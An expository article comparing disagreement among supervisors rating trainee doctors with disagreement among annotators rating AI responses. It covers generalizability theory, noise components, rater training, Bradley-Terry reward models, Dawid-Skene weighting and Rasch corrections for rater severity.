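# Disagreement between clinical supervisors and between AI preference annotators: error or information

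## How trainee doctors and AI responses are rated

After medical school, doctors treat patients under supervision for several years before they may practice alone. Senior doctors observe and rate their work. Similarly, companies that build AI chatbots pay annotators to read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, then use those choices to train the chatbot. In both settings, people who judge the same piece of work often disagree.

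Researchers disagree about what differences between raters mean. Some treat them as measurement error that better training, clearer forms or averaging should remove. Others think that raters notice and value different things, and that averaging discards this information. Both views have supporters in medical education and in machine learning. To follow the argument, readers need to know what raters do and what happens to their ratings afterwards.

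### From a patient encounter to a committee decision

Workplace-based assessment means rating trainees as they care for patients in ordinary clinical practice. It came after a long effort by medical schools to take personal judgment out of testing. Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, trace that effort to the 1960s, when schools introduced multiple-choice tests because many people considered oral examinations unreliable and biased. Workplace tools followed in the 1990s, as interest shifted to how trainees perform in clinical settings.

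After watching a first-year resident (a doctor in specialty training) take a history from a patient with chest pain, a supervisor may fill in a Mini Clinical Evaluation Exercise, or mini-CEX, a short form for scoring one observed encounter. The form dates from 1995 and is one of the most common workplace assessments, according to *Examining the educational impact of the mini-CEX*. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) describes it as a "snapshot" of 10 to 20 minutes. The form covers interviewing, physical examination, counseling, clinical judgment and overall competence, and the supervisor is supposed to give the resident specific feedback soon afterwards.

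On the nine-point scale, 1 to 3 is unsatisfactory, 4 to 6 satisfactory and 7 to 9 superior. ABIM advises supervisors to pick the band first and then one of the three numbers inside it. A 4 is satisfactory but "marginal", and means that the resident needs remediation. A one-point difference between two supervisors, 4 against 5, can therefore determine whether a resident is judged to need remediation.

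*The Mini-CEX* (Norcini, Blank and colleagues, 2003), an early large study of the form, collected 1,228 encounters from 21 internal medicine programs. The 316 evaluators rated 421 residents in about three encounters each. Residents scored lowest on physical examination and highest on professionalism, and their ratings rose over the first year of training. Examiners slightly overcompensated for difficult patients, so a mini-CEX score reflects both what the resident did and what the supervisor thought the case demanded.

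Many programs now use entrustment ratings, which record how much supervision a trainee needs for a particular task. The task is usually an "entrustable professional activity", a unit of clinical work that a program can hand over once the trainee can do it unsupervised. Some scales record what the supervisor did. One, quoted in *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments*, runs from "I had to perform the procedure" to "I didn't need to be there". Other scales rate what the trainee could be allowed to do next. Kleijer and colleagues argue that these forward-looking ratings involve more inference, and probably more subjectivity, than a report of what the supervisor has just seen.

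They also distinguish two kinds of entrustment decision. A supervisor makes ad hoc decisions throughout the day, such as whether to leave the trainee alone, and can reverse them the next day. A summative decision gives the trainee lasting permission to do the task at a set level of autonomy. A team usually makes this decision, based on the record of many ad hoc ones.

That record is the portfolio. The resident with the chest-pain patient might collect dozens of ratings over several years. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, analyzed 45,526 observations of ear, nose and throat residents across Taiwan. The median resident had 87 observations from nine supervisors, spread over 11 activities and five settings such as the ward and the operating room. Supervisors used five levels:

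1. the trainee observes without taking an active part;
2. the trainee acts under direct, proactive supervision;
3. the trainee acts under indirect, reactive supervision;
4. the trainee practices independently;
5. the trainee supervises junior learners.

For airway cases, the specialty expects residents to progress from level 2 in their first year of the program to level 5 in their last.

No two supervisors in the Taiwanese data independently rated the same encounter, so disagreement cannot be measured by comparing pairs of ratings. Researchers have to estimate rater differences indirectly, for instance with generalizability theory, which splits the variance of ratings by source. Kleijer and colleagues report that supervisors commonly differ when several of them rate the same learner in the same situation.

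The portfolio goes to a committee. The ACGME accredits US residencies, and its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) require each program to use multiple evaluators and have a clinical competency committee with at least three faculty members. The committee reviews all of a resident's evaluations at least twice a year and advises the program director, who makes the final decision on promotion.

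Golden, Dimeo and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Competency-based Medical Education Within Clinical Competency Committees*, list what such a committee might review: exam scores, workplace assessments, comments from peers and patients, procedure logs and attendance. Their sample form ends with one of four recommendations: promotion, a personal improvement plan, probation or termination. They warn that the data may be incomplete or contradictory and ask members to reconcile the conflicts in discussion. *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform* describes a 2025 pilot in Taiwan in which each committee submitted only one entrustment level per resident and activity, twice a year.

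It is unclear how much the committee's procedure matters. *Reframing Validity* compares two Canadian committees. One checked every data point in every file, and the other spent its meeting time on trainees who needed support. Both found most trainees on track. This evidence comes from one non-voting member's observations of only two committees, but it fits the idea that conflicting ratings matter most for the few trainees near a boundary.

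### From annotators' choices to a reward model

AI developers, by contrast, collect judgments to train language models to produce responses people like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather preference data (records of which response a person judged better) and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that score higher.

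Training on human preferences is now one part of a longer process. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check. Human preferences still matter where no such check exists, as with tone, clarity or the quality of a story.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia had people rate more than 40,000 pairs of AI responses, such as two short stories written by different models for the same request. The prompts came from real users and the responses from 17 models. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. They chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marked both responses invalid. Each also wrote one or two sentences of explanation. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models. More than 6,400 people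 from 77 countries and regions took part, and the scientific and coding tasks required a relevant degree or work experience.

The team then dropped any pair in which an annotator had marked both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues took such a gap as a sign that the task was overly subjective or that annotators had missed something. For the pairs they kept, they averaged the three ratings and rounded the result.

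If four annotators rate the two stories −2, −2, −1 and 2, the procedure keeps the first three ratings, which are closest together, and rounds their average to −2. The dataset then records a clear preference for the first story, and the final score does not include the rating from the annotator who clearly preferred the second. If the three closest ratings were 1, 1 and −1, the average would round to zero. Nvidia published pairs that scored zero but did not train its reward models on them.

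Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 after this cleaning, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They credit the filtering as well as strict recruitment and quality control, so the figure describes the ratings that were kept, not all those that annotators first gave. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labelers comparing two summaries agreed with each other about 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This percentage is not comparable with the kappa because the two measure different things. The 2020 project also tested filtering. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model did better with them than without them. Leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates did not help either.

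*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference data as ground truth. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure and bring their own cultural context, and reasonable annotators may disagree. The vendor that supplies them may also affect the ratings. In the Nvidia data, annotators from one vendor mostly gave strong verdicts, while those from another clustered near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to be decisive, though the prompts also differed.

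### The Bradley-Terry model and a 60/40 split

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a single number, its reward *r*, and converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one response:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, presents the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process, not as a claim that human values are single numbers.

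Training consists of choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B, and 60 choose A. Write *d* for the gap r(A) − r(B) and *p* for the probability of choosing A that this gap implies. The training procedure then minimizes

$$L(d) = -60 \ln p - 40 \ln(1 - p)$$

The minimum lies where *p* equals the observed share, 0.6. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

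$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Two different groups of annotators could produce those 100 votes, 60 for A and 40 for B. In one, every annotator finds the responses close and picks A with probability 0.6 on any given day. In the other, 60 people would always choose A and 40 would always choose B. Both groups' votes yield the same gap of 0.41, which the reward model treats as a mild preference for A. That is a fair description of the annotators in the first group, but nobody in the second has a mild preference.

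Asking the same people to vote again would distinguish a crowd of wavering annotators from a crowd of firm ones. A wavering annotator who picks one response 60% of the time repeats the earlier choice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, while a firm one repeats it every time. This test requires a record of who gave each answer, but a standard reward model receives only the two responses and the choice.

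Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is not given to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's identity and a passing lapse of judgment. Because the model has no access to either, it has to combine their effects into one score.

Datasets that store only the winner lose even more information. If 60 of 100 votes become the single label "A is better", the training data no longer includes the 40 votes for B, and nothing in that pair keeps training from pushing the gap well past 0.41.

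Developers then give the language model a large set of prompts and have it write several responses to each. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what people want, and developers limit how much the language model can change to increase it. Training still favors A in both crowds. This does little harm when annotators waver, but when they are divided, four people in ten get more of a response they would reject every time.

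### Level, pattern and occasion noise

A vocabulary for the ways in which raters differ comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarize it for cancer doctors. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Noise is unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical, and it has these components:

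- **Level noise** is the difference between raters in general severity. One supervisor scores everybody lower than a colleague does.
- **Pattern noise** is the difference in how raters react to particular cases. A supervisor may be hard on poor communication and forgiving about examination technique.
- **Occasion noise** is variation within one rater from one moment to the next, from tiredness or time pressure for example. In the book's scheme it is a part of pattern noise.

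The invented ratings below show all of them. Four supervisors watch recordings of a resident taking a history and examining a knee, and score each on the nine-point scale. A month later they watch the recording of the history-taking again.

| Supervisor | History | Knee examination | Mean of the two | History, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
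| D | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Supervisors A and B differ in level: A is two points more generous on both recordings. C and D have the same mean, so neither is stricter overall, but they react in opposite ways to the two recordings. In this table the variance of the four means is 0.5 and the variance due to pattern is 2. They add up to 2.5, the total variance among supervisors on each recording, as the book's formula requires:

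$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

On the second viewing, shown in the last column, C gives the history a 4 again, so C's low score looks like a settled view. D's score drops from 8 to 6, so part of D's apparent pattern depended on the day of the rating. A single viewing would not have shown this difference between C and D.

Researchers have begun to apply the scheme to judgments about AI. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, put annotators in the rows of a table and test questions in the columns, much as above, and found both level and pattern noise even under laboratory conditions. One measure of pattern noise uses the spread of average labels across questions. If everyone agrees that 60 sentences out of 100 are plausible and 40 are not, that measure is still about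 0.49, because it picks up differences between the sentences. Kejriwal and colleagues therefore added a modified version that is zero when everyone agrees.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) face a similar problem in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, which analyzes how 186 physicians judged whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. Cases typically had two graders, who disagreed 22.5% of the time. Physician identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the grades, which Borgohain and Mariathas equate with level noise. They attribute the 81.8% that neither physician nor criterion explained to pattern and occasion noise together. But their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the 81.8% must also include real differences in quality between the AI answers, which makes it a less reliable result than the low figure for level noise.

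Calling the disagreement between two raters "noise" assumes that their ratings should have matched. The variance can be calculated without that assumption, and it is the same whether one rater is mistaken or each has seen something the other missed.

### Three views of the assessor

*Seeing the 'black box' differently* (Gingerich and colleagues, 2014) compares three main perspectives in medical education on why supervisors disagree when they rate trainee doctors.

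One view is that assessors can be trained. On this view, supervisors give different ratings because they apply the criteria incorrectly, compare trainees against different standards or draw unjustified inferences, so supervisor D needs training in what a 4 and an 8 mean.

Another view is that assessors are fallible, because human cognition is limited and the immediate context sways people haphazardly. D might know the criteria well and still have rated the history more generously because the previous recording was dreadful. Teaching D the criteria again would not help much.

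In the last view, assessors are meaningfully idiosyncratic. Experts understand complicated situations by drawing inferences and attending to context, and their different ratings may be legitimate interpretations based on experience. C's 4 for the history might reflect years of seeing what happens when a doctor misses a patient's hesitation.

Gingerich and colleagues describe the perspectives as distinct but not mutually exclusive. They find limitations in each and propose that researchers and practitioners use aspects of all three. That seems reasonable given the table of invented ratings, since D's change of mind and C's steady 4 need different explanations.

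Their account concerns supervisors in clinical workplaces. Annotators of AI responses work under rather different conditions:

| | Supervisors rating trainees | Annotators rating AI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Faculty and chief residents | Paid annotators, with specialists for some subjects |
| What they know of the case | They watch the encounter and often know the trainee already | They read the conversation and the two responses, and may search the internet |
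| How many rate the same thing | One per encounter in the data of Chen and colleagues | Three to five per pair in the data of Wang and colleagues |
| Whether reasons are recorded | The Taiwanese platform stores written feedback with the rating | One or two sentences per choice in the Nvidia data; a standard Bradley-Terry reward model uses only the choice |
| What decision follows | A committee advises on promotion, an improvement plan, probation or termination, and the program director decides | Developers train a reward model, whose scores then shape the AI system's responses |

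## The view that disagreement is error

Researchers who treat disagreement as error argue that a result should not depend on who happens to give the rating. Residents do not choose which supervisors watch them, and developers have little control over which annotator picks up a particular task. If a resident passes with one set of supervisors but would have failed with another, the decision depends partly on who the supervisors were.

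*Nuance and Noise* (Chan, Sherbino and Mercuri, 2017) analyzed 1,498 emergency medicine shift ratings that 82 doctors gave 23 second-year residents at three Canadian hospitals. On the seven-point scale, the residents' average rose by 0.32 points between the first four weeks of the year and the last. The standard deviation in rater severity was about 0.36 points (the square root of the rater variance in the statistical model). A shift with a supervisor one standard deviation stricter than average therefore lowered a resident's score by about as much as a year of training raised it. The program wanted residents to average more than 6.25 in the last four weeks before they moved up to senior status. Residents typically received six or seven ratings in four weeks, so two strict supervisors could determine whether a resident near that threshold met it.

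Disagreement between supervisors can be a problem even when none of them is mistaken. Each may notice something real, but a resident hears from only a few of them, and others would have noticed other things. Someone who values those differences can still object when a resident's career depends on which supervisors were on shift.

Developers face a similar problem when they compare models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that two equally good models can get different ratings because one was assigned a harsher rater. They think this may affect AI labels more than school exams. Testing companies keep large pools of trained essay raters, many of whom do the job for years. AI annotators often join smaller pools for a single project, and in a small pool a few unusual raters can shift the results.

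### Splitting the variance of ratings

Generalizability theory treats each rating of a resident as a sample from all the ratings the resident might have received from other supervisors, on other tasks and in other settings. The average of all those ratings is the resident's "universe score", and any difference between a single rating and that average counts as error. Researchers estimate how much each source, such as the supervisor or the task, contributes to the variance in ratings, then use the estimates to predict how dependable an average of several ratings would be.

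The Taiwanese study of ear, nose and throat residents did this with ratings of 466 residents by 448 supervisors. Chen and colleagues split the variance as follows:

| Source | Variance | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.32 | 26.9% | Some residents get higher ratings than others overall |
| Supervisor | 0.13 | 10.8% | Some supervisors are stricter than others |
| Activity | 0.05 | 4.2% | Some clinical activities get lower ratings |
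| Setting | 0.03 | 2.5% | Ratings differ between, say, the ward and the operating room |
| Resident × supervisor | 0.12 | 10.4% | A supervisor rates a particular resident higher or lower than usual |
| Resident × activity | 0.02 | 2.0% | A resident is better at some activities than at others |
| Supervisor × activity | 0.04 | 3.1% | A supervisor is stricter about some activities |
| Residual | 0.47 | 40.1% | Everything else, including the patient, the day and inconsistent rating |

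In the vocabulary of noise, the supervisor variance of 0.13 is level noise and the resident × supervisor variance of 0.12 is pattern noise. Occasion noise is part of the residual, mixed with real changes in the resident's performance.

The generalizability coefficient, *G*, estimates how well ratings put residents in order. It divides the resident variance by the sum of that variance and the error that can change the order. For a single observation, this error consists of the two resident interactions and the residual:

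$$0.12 + 0.02 + 0.47 = 0.61$$

$$G = \frac{0.32}{0.32 + 0.61} = \frac{0.32}{0.93} \approx 0.34$$

A coefficient of 1 would mean that one observation of each resident ranked them perfectly. With a coefficient of 0.34, a second set of single observations would probably rank them rather differently.

*G* does not count severity as error, because a strict supervisor who rates everybody lowers all the scores together and does not change the ranking. But residents in different Taiwanese hospitals mostly have different supervisors, and committees need to know whether a resident has reached a certain level, not only how residents rank. Chen and colleagues therefore put more weight on the Phi coefficient, which also counts supervisor, activity and setting differences as error. For one observation, Phi is 0.32 divided by the total variance of 1.18, or about 0.27.

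A single observation then has a total error variance of 0.86, which gives a standard error of about 0.93 on the five-level scale. In airway cases, the specialty expects residents to move from level 3 to level 4 between their third and fourth years in the program. One rating is too imprecise to show whether a resident has made that step.

### Ten ratings from one supervisor or from five

Averaging helps, but each source of error shrinks only if the portfolio includes more examples of that source. With *r* supervisors, *t* activities and *n* observations spread evenly among them, the coefficient becomes

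$$G = \frac{0.32}{0.32 + \frac{0.12}{r} + \frac{0.02}{t} + \frac{0.47}{n}}$$

For ten observations by three supervisors of three activities, this gives 0.77, the figure that Chen and colleagues report. They do not give the results for one or five supervisors with the same number of observations and activities, but these follow from the same variances:

| Supervisors | Resident × supervisor error | Total error | *G* |
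|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.174 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.094 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.80 |

The three portfolios require the same number of forms, but they differ in how often one supervisor's particular view of the resident enters the average. If the same person does all ten ratings, that view is in every one, and averaging cannot remove it. Even with unlimited observations and activities, a single supervisor's *G* would reach only 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, which five supervisors exceed with ten observations.

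The gap grows when severity also counts as error. If the ten observations come from two settings, Phi is about 0.48 with one supervisor and 0.70 with five.

Chen and colleagues projected Phi for several portfolios, using 0.70 and 0.80 as reference points. Twenty observations, from five supervisors, five activities and three settings, gave 0.76. Thirty observations, from six supervisors, six activities and four settings, gave 0.80. Further observations raised Phi more slowly, to 0.87 with 60 and 0.88 with 100. When the researchers held activities and settings fixed, reaching 0.80 took 20 observations by eight supervisors or 30 by six.

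Most Taiwanese residents had plenty of ratings, and the median portfolio, with 87 observations, had a projected Phi of 0.87. But a program that only counts forms would miss how unevenly the ratings were spread. While 88.4% of residents had at least 30 observations, only 70.8% had 30 that also met the targets for supervisors, activities and settings. A typical resident got 27% of all ratings from one supervisor and about half from one setting.

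These projections have two weaknesses with opposite effects, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. The study pools residents from all years of the program, and the specialty expects senior residents to get higher ratings, so part of the resident variance is due to seniority. Ratings may therefore be less dependable for comparing two residents in the same year. On the other hand, the data cover nearly four years and the model has no term for time, so it counts a resident's own progress as residual error, which makes the ratings look less dependable than they are.

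The emergency medicine data help a little here, because all 23 residents were in the same year and the model accounted for their progress. Differences between residents at the start of the year were still the largest source of variance, at 0.39, compared with 0.26 within residents and 0.13 between raters.

The large residual in Taiwan is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues checked whether case complexity explained it. Supervisors gave ratings 0.34 points lower in advanced cases, but adjusting for complexity reduced the residual only from 40.1% to 39.1% of the variance. The form recorded complexity in only two categories, so finer differences between patients could still account for some of the rest.

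Two assessors can agree much more closely when they watch the same performance. *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* (Roduta Roberts, Cook and Chao, 2020) studied a simulated exam in which 95 occupational therapy students each summarized a client's case. After an orientation session on the scoring criteria, two assessors independently scored each student. Differences between students accounted for the largest share of the variance in scores, at 40% for scores in six separate domains and 81% for a single overall score. Differences in severity between paired assessors accounted for only 3% and 7%.

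The threefold difference between the exam and the Taiwanese platform overstates any advantage the exam has in measuring trainees. Each student performed once, so a good or bad day counts as a difference between students, whereas in the Taiwanese data it falls into the residual. The exam results still suggest that assessors with shared criteria can mostly agree about what they have just seen, and that more of the trouble in clinical practice comes from the variety of patients, days and supervisors.

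### Trials of rater training

If supervisors disagree because they apply the criteria differently, then training should bring their ratings closer together. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, describe the main methods:

- **Rater error training** warns raters about common faults, such as leniency or letting an overall impression color every score.
- **Behavioral observation training** teaches them to record what the trainee does before they judge it.
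- **Performance dimension training** explains each quality on the form and gives examples.
- **Frame-of-reference training** teaches a shared standard for each score.

*Teaching raters to see* (Setnik, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes frame-of-reference sessions, in which raters look at examples of good and bad performance, practice scoring them, compare their scores with experts' scores and discuss their reasons. Supervisors might watch a recorded history-taking, find that their scores range from 4 to 8, and work out what a 6 should look like.

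Rater training works reasonably well outside medicine. Vergis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which all the training methods had moderate benefits and frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most. In medical education they found 14 controlled studies, ten of them randomized, with disappointing results. None of the four studies on technical skills found an effect, and four of the ten studies on other skills, such as taking a history, found one.

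The best evidence in favor is a randomized trial by Eric Holmboe and colleagues, the only study in the review that Vergis and colleagues rate as high quality. Internal medicine supervisors attended a four-day workshop on using the mini-CEX, then rated scripted encounters on video. The trained group agreed with one another significantly more than the control group did, and the effect was still there eight months later. In another positive study, a one-hour session made doctors more accurate at scoring history-taking and physical examination on a checklist. The other two positive studies found that written reports at the end of a rotation improved, but this does not mean that supervisors agreed more on scores.

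Some of the null results are weak evidence about whether training works. In one study, eight surgeons rated a video of knot tying. Reliability was 0.80 without training and 0.71 with it, so there was little disagreement for training to remove. Another study randomized 47 surgeons and had them rate ten trainees' suturing and knot tying. Agreement was slightly better with training, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a comparison of two courses, accuracy was 88% with the long course and 80% with the short one, which was also not a significant difference. Only two of the 14 studies reported calculating how many participants they needed, and many were small enough to miss a modest effect.

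Trials on simulated exams have also had mixed results. The review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a study in which 21 doctors scored videos of 242 medical students examining a patient. Some of the doctors had attended a 90-minute workshop, which had no measurable effect on their accuracy but made them stricter. If only some of a school's examiners attended such a workshop, it could add to the differences between them. *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2023) reports better results with 36 physical therapists who had never examined students in this format. Those who took two 90-minute online sessions came closer to the correct scores than those who studied the scoring guide on their own, and kept this advantage at follow-up.

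Changing the assessment form can also increase agreement. Donato, Pangaro and colleagues (2008) tested a new form for observing residents in a randomized trial, *Evaluation of a novel assessment form for observing medical residents*. Agreement between supervisors was 0.52 on a kappa scale with the new form and 0.30 with the existing one. Supervisors using the new form also wrote nearly twice as many evaluative observations. But the form may have made them too severe, so accuracy may not have improved in every respect along with agreement.

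A long course on a specific form seems worth trying, but there is little reason to expect much from a short video. Most of the trials used recorded encounters, so it is uncertain how much any benefit would carry over to a busy ward. The guidelines *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills* recommend training observers but predict that it will reduce their differences without eliminating them. Programs would therefore still need several supervisors per resident, as the Taiwanese calculations also suggest.

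### Voting, weighting and filtering

A four-day workshop would be impractical for a project like Nvidia's, which had more than 6,400 annotators. AI developers write instructions and screen annotators, but they deal with much of the remaining disagreement when they combine the labels.

The simplest method is majority voting, which keeps the most common label for each item and discards the others. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

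$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. This benefit depends on annotators being right more often than wrong and on their errors being independent. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than any one of them. If they all share a misconception, such as a common myth about nutrition, extra votes only make the wrong answer look more certain.

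Majority voting also gives careless annotators the same weight as careful ones. The Dawid-Skene method instead weights annotators by their estimated accuracy. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published it in 1979 to deal with errors in patient records, and researchers now use it for many kinds of labels.

Suppose that Ines picks the better of two AI answers 90% of the time, while Omar and Ruth manage 60% each. On one pair, Ines chooses answer A and the other two choose B. If A is better, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. Assuming that either answer was equally likely to be better before anyone voted,

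$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 0.8$$

Majority voting would label B the better answer. The Dawid-Skene method favors A, with 80% confidence.

Nobody knows the annotators' accuracies beforehand, because measuring them would require the correct labels. The method therefore estimates the accuracies and the labels together. It can start from the majority votes, work out how often each annotator matches them, use those rates as weights to revise the labels, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. The full version estimates each annotator's error rate separately for each possible label, so it can also correct for an annotator who chooses "much better" too readily.

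It may seem odd that this is possible without any correct answers, but agreement rates contain the necessary information. Two annotators with accuracies *p* and *q* agree when both are right or both are wrong. Ines therefore agrees with Omar on 58% of pairs, and with Ruth on 58%, but Omar and Ruth agree with each other on only 52%. For any two annotators,

$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

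The left side is 0.16 for each of Ines's two pairings and 0.04 for Omar and Ruth. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only Ines's accuracy:

$$(2p_{\text{Ines}} - 1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

So her accuracy is 0.9, as assumed (or 0.1, if annotators could be worse than chance). With real data, the agreement rates are estimates, so the method needs many items labeled by more than one annotator.

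Developers can also have annotators talk through their differences or ask another person to break a tie. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) calls this harmonization and says it suits projects that need one good reference text, such as a summary.

Another common response is to remove the items on which people disagree most, as Nvidia did with its most disputed pairs. According to Kraus and Kroll, developers take low agreement as a sign that an item is hard, so they exclude it or put it in a separate set. Excluding items makes sense when the task was unclear, but a hard item may still have a right answer, and a model trained without hard items may do badly on them later.

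### Correcting for strict raters

When annotators give scores, researchers can estimate how strict each one is and correct for it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. Generalizability theory estimates how much severity varies across a whole group of raters, whereas this model gives every rater a severity of their own. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write it as

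$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater *j* gives answer *n* the score *k* on criterion *i* rather than the score just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is how reluctant that rater is to go from the lower score to *k*.

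If an answer has a quality of 1 and the criterion and step terms are zero, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% chance, of choosing the higher of two neighboring scores. A strict rater with a severity of 0.5 has a 62% chance. The model estimates the answer's quality from many such scores, so a 5 from the strict rater indicates higher quality than a 5 from the lenient one.

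This works only if raters score some of the same items. If one person rates only the first model's answers and another rates only the second's, low scores for the second model could mean weak answers or a strict rater, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Workplace assessment has the same problem, because supervisors rarely rate the same encounter.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, in which 15 people had scored summaries from 19 sources. In the raw averages, a conventionally trained model called T5 scored higher than every model trained on human feedback. After the correction, two of those models ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. The top-ranked one had been at a disadvantage in the raw averages because its raters were strict and one of them tended to avoid both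 ends of the scale.

If the correction is right, a developer who relied on the raw averages would have picked the wrong model. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each source of summaries because they could not estimate a version that included the source. Scores from separate fits do not necessarily share a zero point, which makes the new ranking less secure. They also had no outside measure of quality to show which ranking was better.

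Other work uses Rasch models to study LLM judges, language models that score answers or essays in place of people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Taking 200 points off every essay would not change a judge's correlation with human scores, so developers who check only correlations would miss a difference large enough to fail a student.

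A new version of a judge could also shift its scores by as much as 133 points. Averaging several scores from the same judge made the result more stable but no more accurate, because a strict judge was strict each time. Correcting a judge's scores against human scores on 30 to 100 essays worked better. In the worst case, this reduced the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. The correction addressed level noise but did not remove pattern noise, which is disagreement about particular essays.

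A single severity score may not describe a judge well. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine language models ten questions about social media comments, on topics such as insults, violence and hate speech. All nine marked comments as hateful more readily than the median human annotator. But they generally marked dehumanization, violence and genocide less readily than their overall severity would predict. Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the severity of four of the models.

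Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the models agreed well on the violence question even though its answer scale was faulty. A stronger answer should require a more violent comment, but the estimated steps between the answers were out of order. Because the models used the scale in much the same way, someone who measured only agreement would have missed the fault.

Even when people and language models broadly agree on quality, they may find different cases difficult. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared eight human raters with 17 language models on 1,600 summaries. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each group's ratings and examined the residuals, the differences between the actual ratings and those the Rasch model predicted. The two groups' quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but their residuals correlated at only 0.15. Using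 just the human experts and the larger language models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, while the rank correlation for residuals stayed at 0.09. Language models had more trouble judging whether a summary matched its source, and people had more trouble judging coherence.

The leftover differences could be carelessness, ambiguous summaries or something the Rasch model leaves out. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, note that the standard version assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that their severity stays constant. They propose a version that allows for fatigue, learning and the influence of the previous case. More generally, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often look quite different from the human test results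 for which statisticians developed this family of models.

### When there is a single right value

Each of these methods estimates a single value for each resident or answer. This value is the average rating across all the supervisors who might have rated the resident in generalizability theory, the true label in the Dawid-Skene method, and the quality θ in the Rasch model. Kraus and Kroll say that majority voting, harmonization and filtering also assume that a single hidden value lies behind the labels and that disagreement obscures it.

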